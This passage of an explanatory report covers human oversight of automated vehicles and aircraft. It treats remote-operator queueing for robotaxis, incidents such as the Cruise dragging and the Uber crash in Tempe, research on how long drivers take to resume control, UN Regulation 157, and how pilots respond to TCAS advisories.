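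$$W = \rho\,\frac{\tau(1+c^2)}{2} + \rho W \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot\tau$$

With a mean handling time of 30 seconds, the mean wait before the operator starts on a request is as follows.

| Handling times | Operator busy 70% | Busy 80% | Busy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 35 s | 60 s | 135 s |
| Exponential (standard deviation equal to the mean) | 70 s | 120 s | 270 s |
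| Standard deviation twice the mean | 175 s | 300 s | 675 s |

The bottom row describes an operator who, for example, handles nine requests in ten in 10 seconds and the tenth in three and a half minutes, which still averages 30 seconds. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the standard deviation of the time operators spent on a selected drone was about 0.7 of the mean. With that much variation, the wait would be 90 seconds when the operator is busy 80% of the time.

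One remedy is to give the long requests to a second operator. In the nine-in-ten example where the operator is busy 80% of the time, the short requests would then wait less than 2 seconds on average. The long requests would wait over two minutes, which is a poor result if they include the emergencies.

Pooling staff helps much more. If 70 operators share one queue and are each busy 80% of the time, with exponentially distributed handling times averaging 30 seconds, the mean wait falls to about 0.1 seconds because an operator is nearly always free. This calculation still assumes that requests arrive independently, so pooling gives little protection when a single event causes hundreds of vehicles to need help at once.

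### What robotaxi staff can do

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, and remote staff help when the car's software is uncertain what to do. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies to describe this work. Remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, have very limited powers (Aurora, 2026). They can send information or advice when a lorry signals for it, and the lorry follows the advice only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

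Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, works in much the same way. According to Waymo's letter, its staff do not watch any vehicle continuously. The driving software sends a question, and a trained agent from a shared pool answers it, then takes the next request from any car. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path leads round an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime and resolves most questions before an agent answers. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and fixed steering angles, but had used it only in training.

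Tesla allows its staff to do more. According to Tesla's letter, they can advise the car, change its path or destination, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, operate its door locks and reboot its systems. As a last resort, an operator can drive the car directly, but it must be stationary when they take over, and the software limits its speed to 10 mph. Operators can connect to a car only when Tesla's internal software assigns them to it.

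Neither company lists a command for stopping a moving car that has not asked for help, although Tesla's list gives only examples. In the terms used earlier, this is intervention on request. It avoids the vigilance decrement because nobody has to watch a car that is driving normally. The request also alerts the operator, which should remove most of the unnoticed waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured. However, no remote operator is looking for problems the car fails to detect, so these may go unnoticed until a passenger or police officer points them out or there is a crash.

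### Staffing and response times

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but it is not a true staffing ratio, because some of the cars will be parked or charging, no agent has a fixed group of cars, and the 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency services. Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

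The fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of how long each car would have to drive between requests that need an agent for one agent to cover 43 vehicles. If each request took 30 seconds of the agent's time, the interval would have to be at least 21 minutes, or about half an hour to keep agents less than 70% busy. Waymo's 400,000 trips a week come to about 34 trips per agent per hour on duty. Neither figure measures the agents' actual workload, because nobody outside the company knows how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the companies' published letters confirm that they refused.

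Waymo's response times are also only partly public. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, who make up about half the workforce. The average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", so most of it must go to the agent's reading and deciding. Waymo did not give the spread or the worst case, though rare long waits matter most for safety. Tesla's letter included no staff numbers or response times.

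No federal standards cover this work, and companies' rules differ widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, has shifts of under eight hours with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

### Wrong advice

An operator who answers quickly can still be wrong. In 2021, a Waymo car carrying a passenger got stuck near traffic cones in Chandler, Arizona, and the company acknowledged that its remote staff had given the car incorrect guidance.

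A more serious mistake happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped correctly and sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

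Waymo and the other companies say that their software will reject unsafe advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is probably sound for hazards that the car can detect, but software can't reliably check the answer to a question it needed a person to settle. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. In Austin, the car requested help because its software couldn't tell whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

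Markey's office also asks whether the agent was looking at out-of-date images. A split-second delay seems unlikely to explain the mistake, since the car had already stopped for the bus and the arms were still out when it left. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The car might have stayed stopped without the agent, so in this case the human safeguard seems to have led to the violation.

### The San Francisco power cut

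On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

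According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its service was small, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

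Even a large pool of agents can fall behind when many cars ask for help at once. Roughly, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute, so if 1,500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits almost 11 minutes. Waymo has not published how many agents were free that evening or how long each answer took, so the real waits may have been quite different. The queue formula cannot estimate these waits, because the backlog keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

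The city's emergency dispatchers, the people best placed to report a car blocking an ambulance, also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone. One spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

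The stalled cars also blocked each other. According to an essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. The fan-out formulas don't account for such blockages because they assume that vehicles are independent.

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. His distinction is useful, but the software's rule for when to contact remote staff helped create the backlog. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the fan-out study, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

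Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Fewer requests for help mean a longer neglect time, which is the most direct way to raise capacity, but the cars also get fewer human checks. Waymo also gave hotline staff more training and set up a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service, call in more staff or move work to another centre. That deals with overload from any cause if the company acts before the queue forms, although cars already on the road when the power fails will still need somewhere safe to stop.

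### When the automatic fallback causes the harm

The companies say their main protection against slow or mistaken staff is that a car can always bring itself to a safe state. The power cut showed that a car stopped in a traffic lane may be safe for its passengers but block an ambulance. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed a worse problem with this approach.

A car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi ran her over and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side-on collision. It then began pulling over automatically with the woman trapped underneath. Cruise said the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet, and she was severely injured.

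Remote staff were connected to the car but did not prevent this. The Autopian quotes notes that Cruise's interviewer took at the time, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel cited in its report for the company. According to the notes, one remote assistant saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". It is unclear whether either could have stopped it in time. At 3 mph, a car covers 20 feet in about 4.5 seconds, during which an operator would have had to understand the scene, choose a command and send it. This evidence warrants some caution because the notes came from Cruise and, as Smith (2024) pointed out, Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors.

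Stopping had been the right response. The second automatic action caused the harm from the dragging, and the software triggered it because it had misinterpreted the first few seconds. A fallback depends on the same sensors and software as normal driving, so whatever causes a wrong decision can also trigger the wrong fallback. A human check would have been useful after the car stopped and before it moved again, when a short wait would have done little harm.

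Events followed that order in a later collision in Santa Monica. A Waymo car braked, hit a student at low speed and stopped in its lane almost at once, according to the NTSB. A remote agent called the emergency services and only then directed the car to the kerb. This was a much easier case than Cruise's, because the student had minor injuries and had already walked away from the road.

Requiring every car to stay put after a collision would create another danger on fast roads, where the next driver may not stop in time. Waymo says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after they detect a collision, with or without an operator's confirmation. Pulling over is safe only if the car can first determine that nobody is underneath it.

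## Drivers taking over from automated cars

The operator of a privately owned automated car is the driver, who sits at the controls and can brake or steer directly. The driver's duties before an emergency depend on the level of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed. The driver can override anything it does, but has to watch the road the whole time and step in without being prompted. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. At Level 3 the car monitors the road itself, so the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when prompted. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is the best-known Level 3 system.

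Many Level 2 cars also issue takeover requests, but drivers cannot depend on them. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for either request would almost certainly have responded too late.

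### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to take over, or from the dangerous event if there is no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Because these are group averages, some individual drivers were faster or slower than the range suggests.

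The highest average takeover time, 19.79 seconds, is an outlier. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that no other average exceeded 8.7 seconds. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mainly shows that drivers who have a minute to take over will use some of that time.

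Elsewhere, takeover times also varied with urgency, though by less, averaging 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time reflects how quickly drivers want to respond as well as how quickly they can. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over.

Takeover time also depends on what drivers are doing beforehand. In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were also about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

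The published average takeover times are probably too low, because drivers get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested under several conditions, whereas an owner might go months without an urgent takeover. The averages also leave out the drivers who never responded. But only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may respond more slowly because they are in no danger. It is hard to tell which of these biases is larger.

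Drivers took over faster in real test cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, cite a study of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across the manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues put the overall average at 1.14 seconds. But companies employ test drivers to watch the road, so these times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner who is reading would take over.

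Planned takeovers, such as those before a motorway exit, can take much longer. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people resume control with no time pressure, after either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the participants were aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. The slowest drivers would presumably have responded faster in an emergency. Even so, responses were slower and more variable when drivers were occupied with another task, as Level 3 allows them to be.

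### What the average leaves out

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers consider the range of takeover times, not just the average. Real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, like the invented ones in the earlier timing example. Zhang and colleagues note that collision risk depends on the outliers. They found that conditions with slower averages also had more spread, so an average gives some information about the slow responses, though it cannot show how often a driver will be asleep.

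The first touch of the controls is also only the start of a takeover, because the driver still has to avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues call the time left for this the takeover buffer:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

Many experiments use a time budget of 7 seconds. In one that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers in heavy traffic took an average of 3.52 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, only about 1% of these drivers would take longer than 7 seconds. But in another experiment in the review, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions down to a preset rate. With a 7-second budget, that leaves 3 seconds to take over, and under the same lognormal assumption about 63% of the young drivers would take longer. This comparison is rough because the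 two figures come from different experiments.

Researchers variously recommend giving drivers from 5 to 15 seconds to take over. They disagree partly because they tested different speeds, traffic and drivers, and partly because some wanted only to prevent collisions while others also wanted drivers to feel comfortable.

Drivers may take over quickly but still respond poorly. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under time pressure or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions drivers who pressed the brake after a takeover request but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. Researchers who recorded only takeover time would count these responses as successes.

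### Takeovers on real roads

Most of this evidence comes from drivers responding to takeover requests in a simulator. Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without a request, and researchers have had few detailed recordings of these takeovers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each 20-second clip combines video of the road with records of the car's motion, the driver's inputs and the state of the automation.

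Many of these takeovers were routine, because the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the automation disengaged.

The logged moment of disengagement is a poor starting point for measuring how quickly a driver responded, because pressing the brake commonly switches the automation off and the driver's action will therefore often come first. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, so this order does not mean that most drivers foresaw the trouble well in advance.

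More worryingly, time to collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) often fell lower after the automation disengaged than before. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, and in 78.5% of them the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

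Braking takes time to reverse a dangerous approach. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the amount by which the car is braking harder than the vehicle ahead, time to collision changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Time to collision, the gap $s$ divided by the closing speed $c$, starts to rise only when the driver's deceleration $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, this takes gentle braking of just over 0.6 m/s². With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it takes more than 5 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. A driver who takes over late therefore has to brake much harder before the time to collision begins to rise.

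The 78.5% figure is partly a result of how Wang and Zhou chose the cases. If a car is already closing on another at disengagement, the time to collision will keep falling until the driver has braked hard enough. The proportion was 62.5% among all 3,827 cases with measurements before and after, including those where the gap was no longer closing. Neither figure shows that the takeover made things worse, since nobody knows what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts in the closing cases were over within five seconds.

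They also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of these, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's logged data, appeared there late or did not match it. The recordings do not show whether a sensor or the software was at fault, but they suggest that drivers sometimes have to respond to vehicles that the automation has not properly registered.

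The recordings came from the researchers' own drives around Tampa, Florida, and from users of openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install in their cars, so the drivers were not a cross-section of car owners. People who install openpilot probably know more than most about what automation can and cannot do, and some of them contributed far more clips than others. In about two-thirds of the clips, the manufacturer's own system was driving and openpilot was only recording.

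The dataset also contains only takeovers, so it cannot show how often drivers should have taken over but did not. It has no video of the driver's face, so it does not show who was distracted. Calculating the chance of a failed intervention would require continuous recordings of ordinary driving, including times when nobody touched the controls.

### Watching the hazard without acting

Drivers can fail to intervene even when they are looking straight at the hazard. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo showed this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Participants supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation was set up to ignore.

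Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. They had detected it but had not understood that they needed to act. They seem to have judged the car more by its half hour of faultless driving than by the instructions. This resembles automation bias, except that the drivers trusted the car's behaviour rather than a recommendation.

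A test track may exaggerate the problem, because participants could have assumed that the researchers would not let them get hurt. Real crashes suggest that the test setting is not the only cause. In 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published findings from its investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least 5 seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least 10 seconds. Those times are longer than most of the average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' data. The crash data do not show how many drivers were looking at the hazard, so they cannot be used to distinguish the failure that Volvo found from ordinary distraction.

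### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. Uber was developing the system to work without a human driver, but on this trip the operator had the same task as a Level 2 driver.

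In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cabin video. The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Its lidar measures distance with lasers.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
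| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and steering round her was no longer possible |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 s | The car began to slow down and sounded an alert |
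| 0.02 s | The operator took hold of the steering wheel, which disengaged the automation |
| 0 s | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator began to brake 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car had detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

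The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not respond for another second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the alert sounded only after the delay ended, so she received no signal during that second. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph.

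Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control, to stop the two from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three.

At 44 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, so the operator would have had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before the point of impact. She looked up too late to do that, however fast she reacted. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

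The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, was that the operator did not monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard adequately against their complacency. Uber had originally put two people in each car but removed the second in autumn 2017, which left one person as the main safeguard. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did.

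### Monitoring the driver

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) compared how Level 2 cars then on sale monitored drivers' attention. Most manufacturers' systems inferred it from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only General Motors used a camera facing the driver, and Infiniti's system did not appear to react to inattention.

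Tesla had the most elaborate warnings. If the driver ignored the first message to hold the wheel, the edge of the display began to pulse after about 2 seconds. The car beeped after 15 seconds and beeped more after 25. After 30 seconds it started to slow down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip, and after 37 seconds it switched on its hazard lights. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 900 metres in 30 seconds. Warnings this slow might break a driver's habit of letting go of the wheel, but they could not have helped in an emergency like the one in Tempe.

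Cameras have become more common since then. They measure attention more directly than steering-wheel sensors, since people can hold a wheel without looking at the road. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems, covering driver monitoring, alerts and emergency procedures. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

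Better driver monitoring would probably have helped in Tempe, where the operator spent several seconds looking down. It would have done much less for the 21 drivers in Volvo's experiment, who were already looking at the object, because a camera that tracks where drivers look can't detect whether they realise that the car is about to fail.

Some researchers therefore want to abandon Level 2. Cabrall and colleagues describe a study by Banks and colleagues in which people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads showed signs of complacency and excessive trust. Banks and colleagues argued that drivers should keep control of the steering, the speed or both unless the car does not need a driver at all. Their proposal would free people from supervising the automation, the job they do worst, but it would also remove the help that Level 2 gives attentive drivers. The ADAS-TO recordings show that people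 often step in successfully, but because they leave out the failures, they cannot settle whether Level 2 prevents more crashes than it causes.

### Giving the driver more time

Manufacturers can also design Level 3 cars to request a takeover earlier. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, note that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to take over. They propose an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long each driver will need and adds a suitable buffer. A driver doing a demanding task in heavy traffic would then get an earlier request than one watching an empty road.

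In a simulator study of how much time drivers need after taking over, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash scene 7 seconds ahead. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to colliding and felt more at risk.

The experiment is weaker evidence for a 5-to-6-second buffer than it appears. Every driver had 7 seconds to take over, so the drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds were those who took over within 1 or 2 seconds. They may have done better because they were more alert or skilled, rather than because of the extra time. A stronger test would give similar drivers different amounts of time to take over and compare the results.

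An adaptive budget also depends on predicting a driver's takeover time, which is difficult. Unusual cases, such as a driver who has fallen ill, are the most dangerous and the hardest to predict. Liang and colleagues' review also cites a warning that drivers who get a request too early may see no hazard, take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

A car travelling at 100 km/h would also have to recognise the problem almost 280 metres away to give the driver 10 seconds' notice. That is feasible for the end of a mapped motorway section, but not when another vehicle suddenly cuts in.

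### A request followed by an automatic stop

UN Regulation 157 deals with these problems by requiring an automatic fallback. It sets approval rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. The regulation came into force in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023.

When the system reaches a limit, it must request a takeover and keep driving meanwhile. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. The manoeuvre normally cannot begin until at least 10 seconds after the request, but it may begin at once if the car or the system has a severe fault. For a planned limit, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to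 stop before reaching it.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement. Without these signs, the system must warn the driver and then request a takeover.

The 10 seconds are therefore much less critical than the 7 seconds in an experiment. If a driver needs 15 seconds to take over, the car will already be slowing down instead of hitting whatever triggered the request. A slow response causes only an inconvenient stop, provided that stopping is safe.

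Some emergencies leave no time to ask the driver to take over. The original regulation required the system to detect obstacles at least 46 metres ahead, a distance that a car at 60 km/h covers in less than 3 seconds. A 10-second handover is impossible if an obstacle appears at that range, so the regulation requires the car to brake or take other evasive action by itself when a collision is imminent. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites researchers who recommend that the car also stop automatically, without requesting a takeover, in situations where they found that drivers could hardly ever regain stable control.

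This design is better than one that relies on the driver to respond promptly, but it makes safety depend more on the car's own detection, which failed in the Cruise collision, and on where the car stops. A car travelling at 130 km/h that held its speed for 10 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² would travel more than 500 metres before stopping. It might reach a safer place in that distance, but it could also reach a stretch of road it can't handle.

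### Who is responsible when a Level 2 driver fails

Regulation 157 does not cover Level 2 cars, whose drivers remain responsible for watching the road. Early prosecutions also held drivers responsible for failures. In the Tempe case, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which one of its cars, running on Autopilot, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay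 about $243 million, most of it as punishment. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla avoided the suspension in February 2026 by dropping the term from its marketing in the state. The Volvo results suggest that dropping the name will help only a little, because drivers in that study learned to trust the car from the way it drove, despite explicit instructions.

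NHTSA has focused on the design of safeguards against driver inattention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the regulator found that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla updated the software to make alerts more prominent and checks stricter. Cars with the update continued to crash, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

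## Pilots responding to cockpit warnings and automatic flight controls

Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators, work in pairs and usually have more than a few seconds to deal with a fault. They have only a few seconds to respond to a collision warning. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large transport aircraft carry, is the last protection when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It gives the pilots a manoeuvre to fly but does not move the controls.

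TCAS cannot detect high ground, storms or aircraft without a transponder, the radio device that replies to its signals. It also has no access to controllers' instructions. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) give these limits as a major reason for leaving the decision to pilots, who learn to follow the system's advice unless doing so would be dangerous.

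### The response that TCAS assumes

TCAS contacts nearby transponders once a second and projects each aircraft's path in a straight line. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, a voice announces "traffic, traffic" and the pilots start looking for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The voice gives a command such as "climb, climb", and a display shows the required vertical speed. The pilot should then disengage the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

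Every manoeuvre is vertical, because TCAS measures the other aircraft's bearing too imprecisely to choose between a left and a right turn. To choose between a climb and a descent, the software calculates a path for each, assuming that the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room. An aircraft that is already descending may only have to descend more slowly. If the danger grows, TCAS can raise the required vertical speed to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction. When both aircraft carry TCAS, a data link ensures that they receive opposite instructions.

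Under these assumptions, an aircraft in level flight moves away from its original path by

$$h = v\left(T - d - \frac{v}{2a}\right)$$

where $T$ is the time from the advisory to the closest approach, $d$ the pilot's delay, $v$ the vertical speed and $a$ the vertical acceleration. At 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, an advisory 25 seconds ahead gives about 460 feet. Each extra second of delay costs 25 feet, so a pilot who takes 10 seconds to start gains about 335 feet. One who starts on time but reaches only half the vertical speed gains about 240 feet. A pilot who flies the full manoeuvre in the wrong direction ends up more than 900 feet from where the software expects the aircraft to be.

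### How pilots respond to collision warnings

Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory compared these assumptions with radar recordings of aircraft around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. Pilots responded within 5 seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute in only 13% of climb advisories. In 63%, they maneuvered in the right direction but more slowly or gently than TCAS assumed, and in the other 24% the aircraft moved the wrong way.

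Some of the wrong-way responses were probably sensible. Controllers around Boston often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye in good weather, and TCAS cannot detect this. The practice also helps explain why Kuchar and Drumm counted one advisory every 116 flight hours. But a pilot who maneuvers against an advisory breaks the coordination between the two aircraft.

On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to descend. Before he had finished speaking, the jet's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) advised them to climb. They descended. The crew of a DHL cargo jet also descended, as their own TCAS advised, and the two aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the advisories began. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

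TCAS could have reversed both advisories, but the Russian aircraft had priority in the data link, and its software kept predicting separation based on the pilots' expected climb instead of their measured vertical motion. The aircraft was not climbing, but the predicted separation looked adequate until the last few seconds. European researchers proposed that TCAS check an aircraft's recent vertical motion before relying on a predicted response. They estimated that without a correction, this problem could cause a mid-air collision in Europe about once every four years.

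A later study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), covered a much larger area. It used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, with more than nine million flight hours. Michalski and Drozdowski worked for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. They used a strict method to classify pilots' responses 8 seconds into first advisories that lasted at least that long. They classed 38% of responses as following the advisory, 24% as too weak, 34% as in the opposite direction and the rest as excessive.

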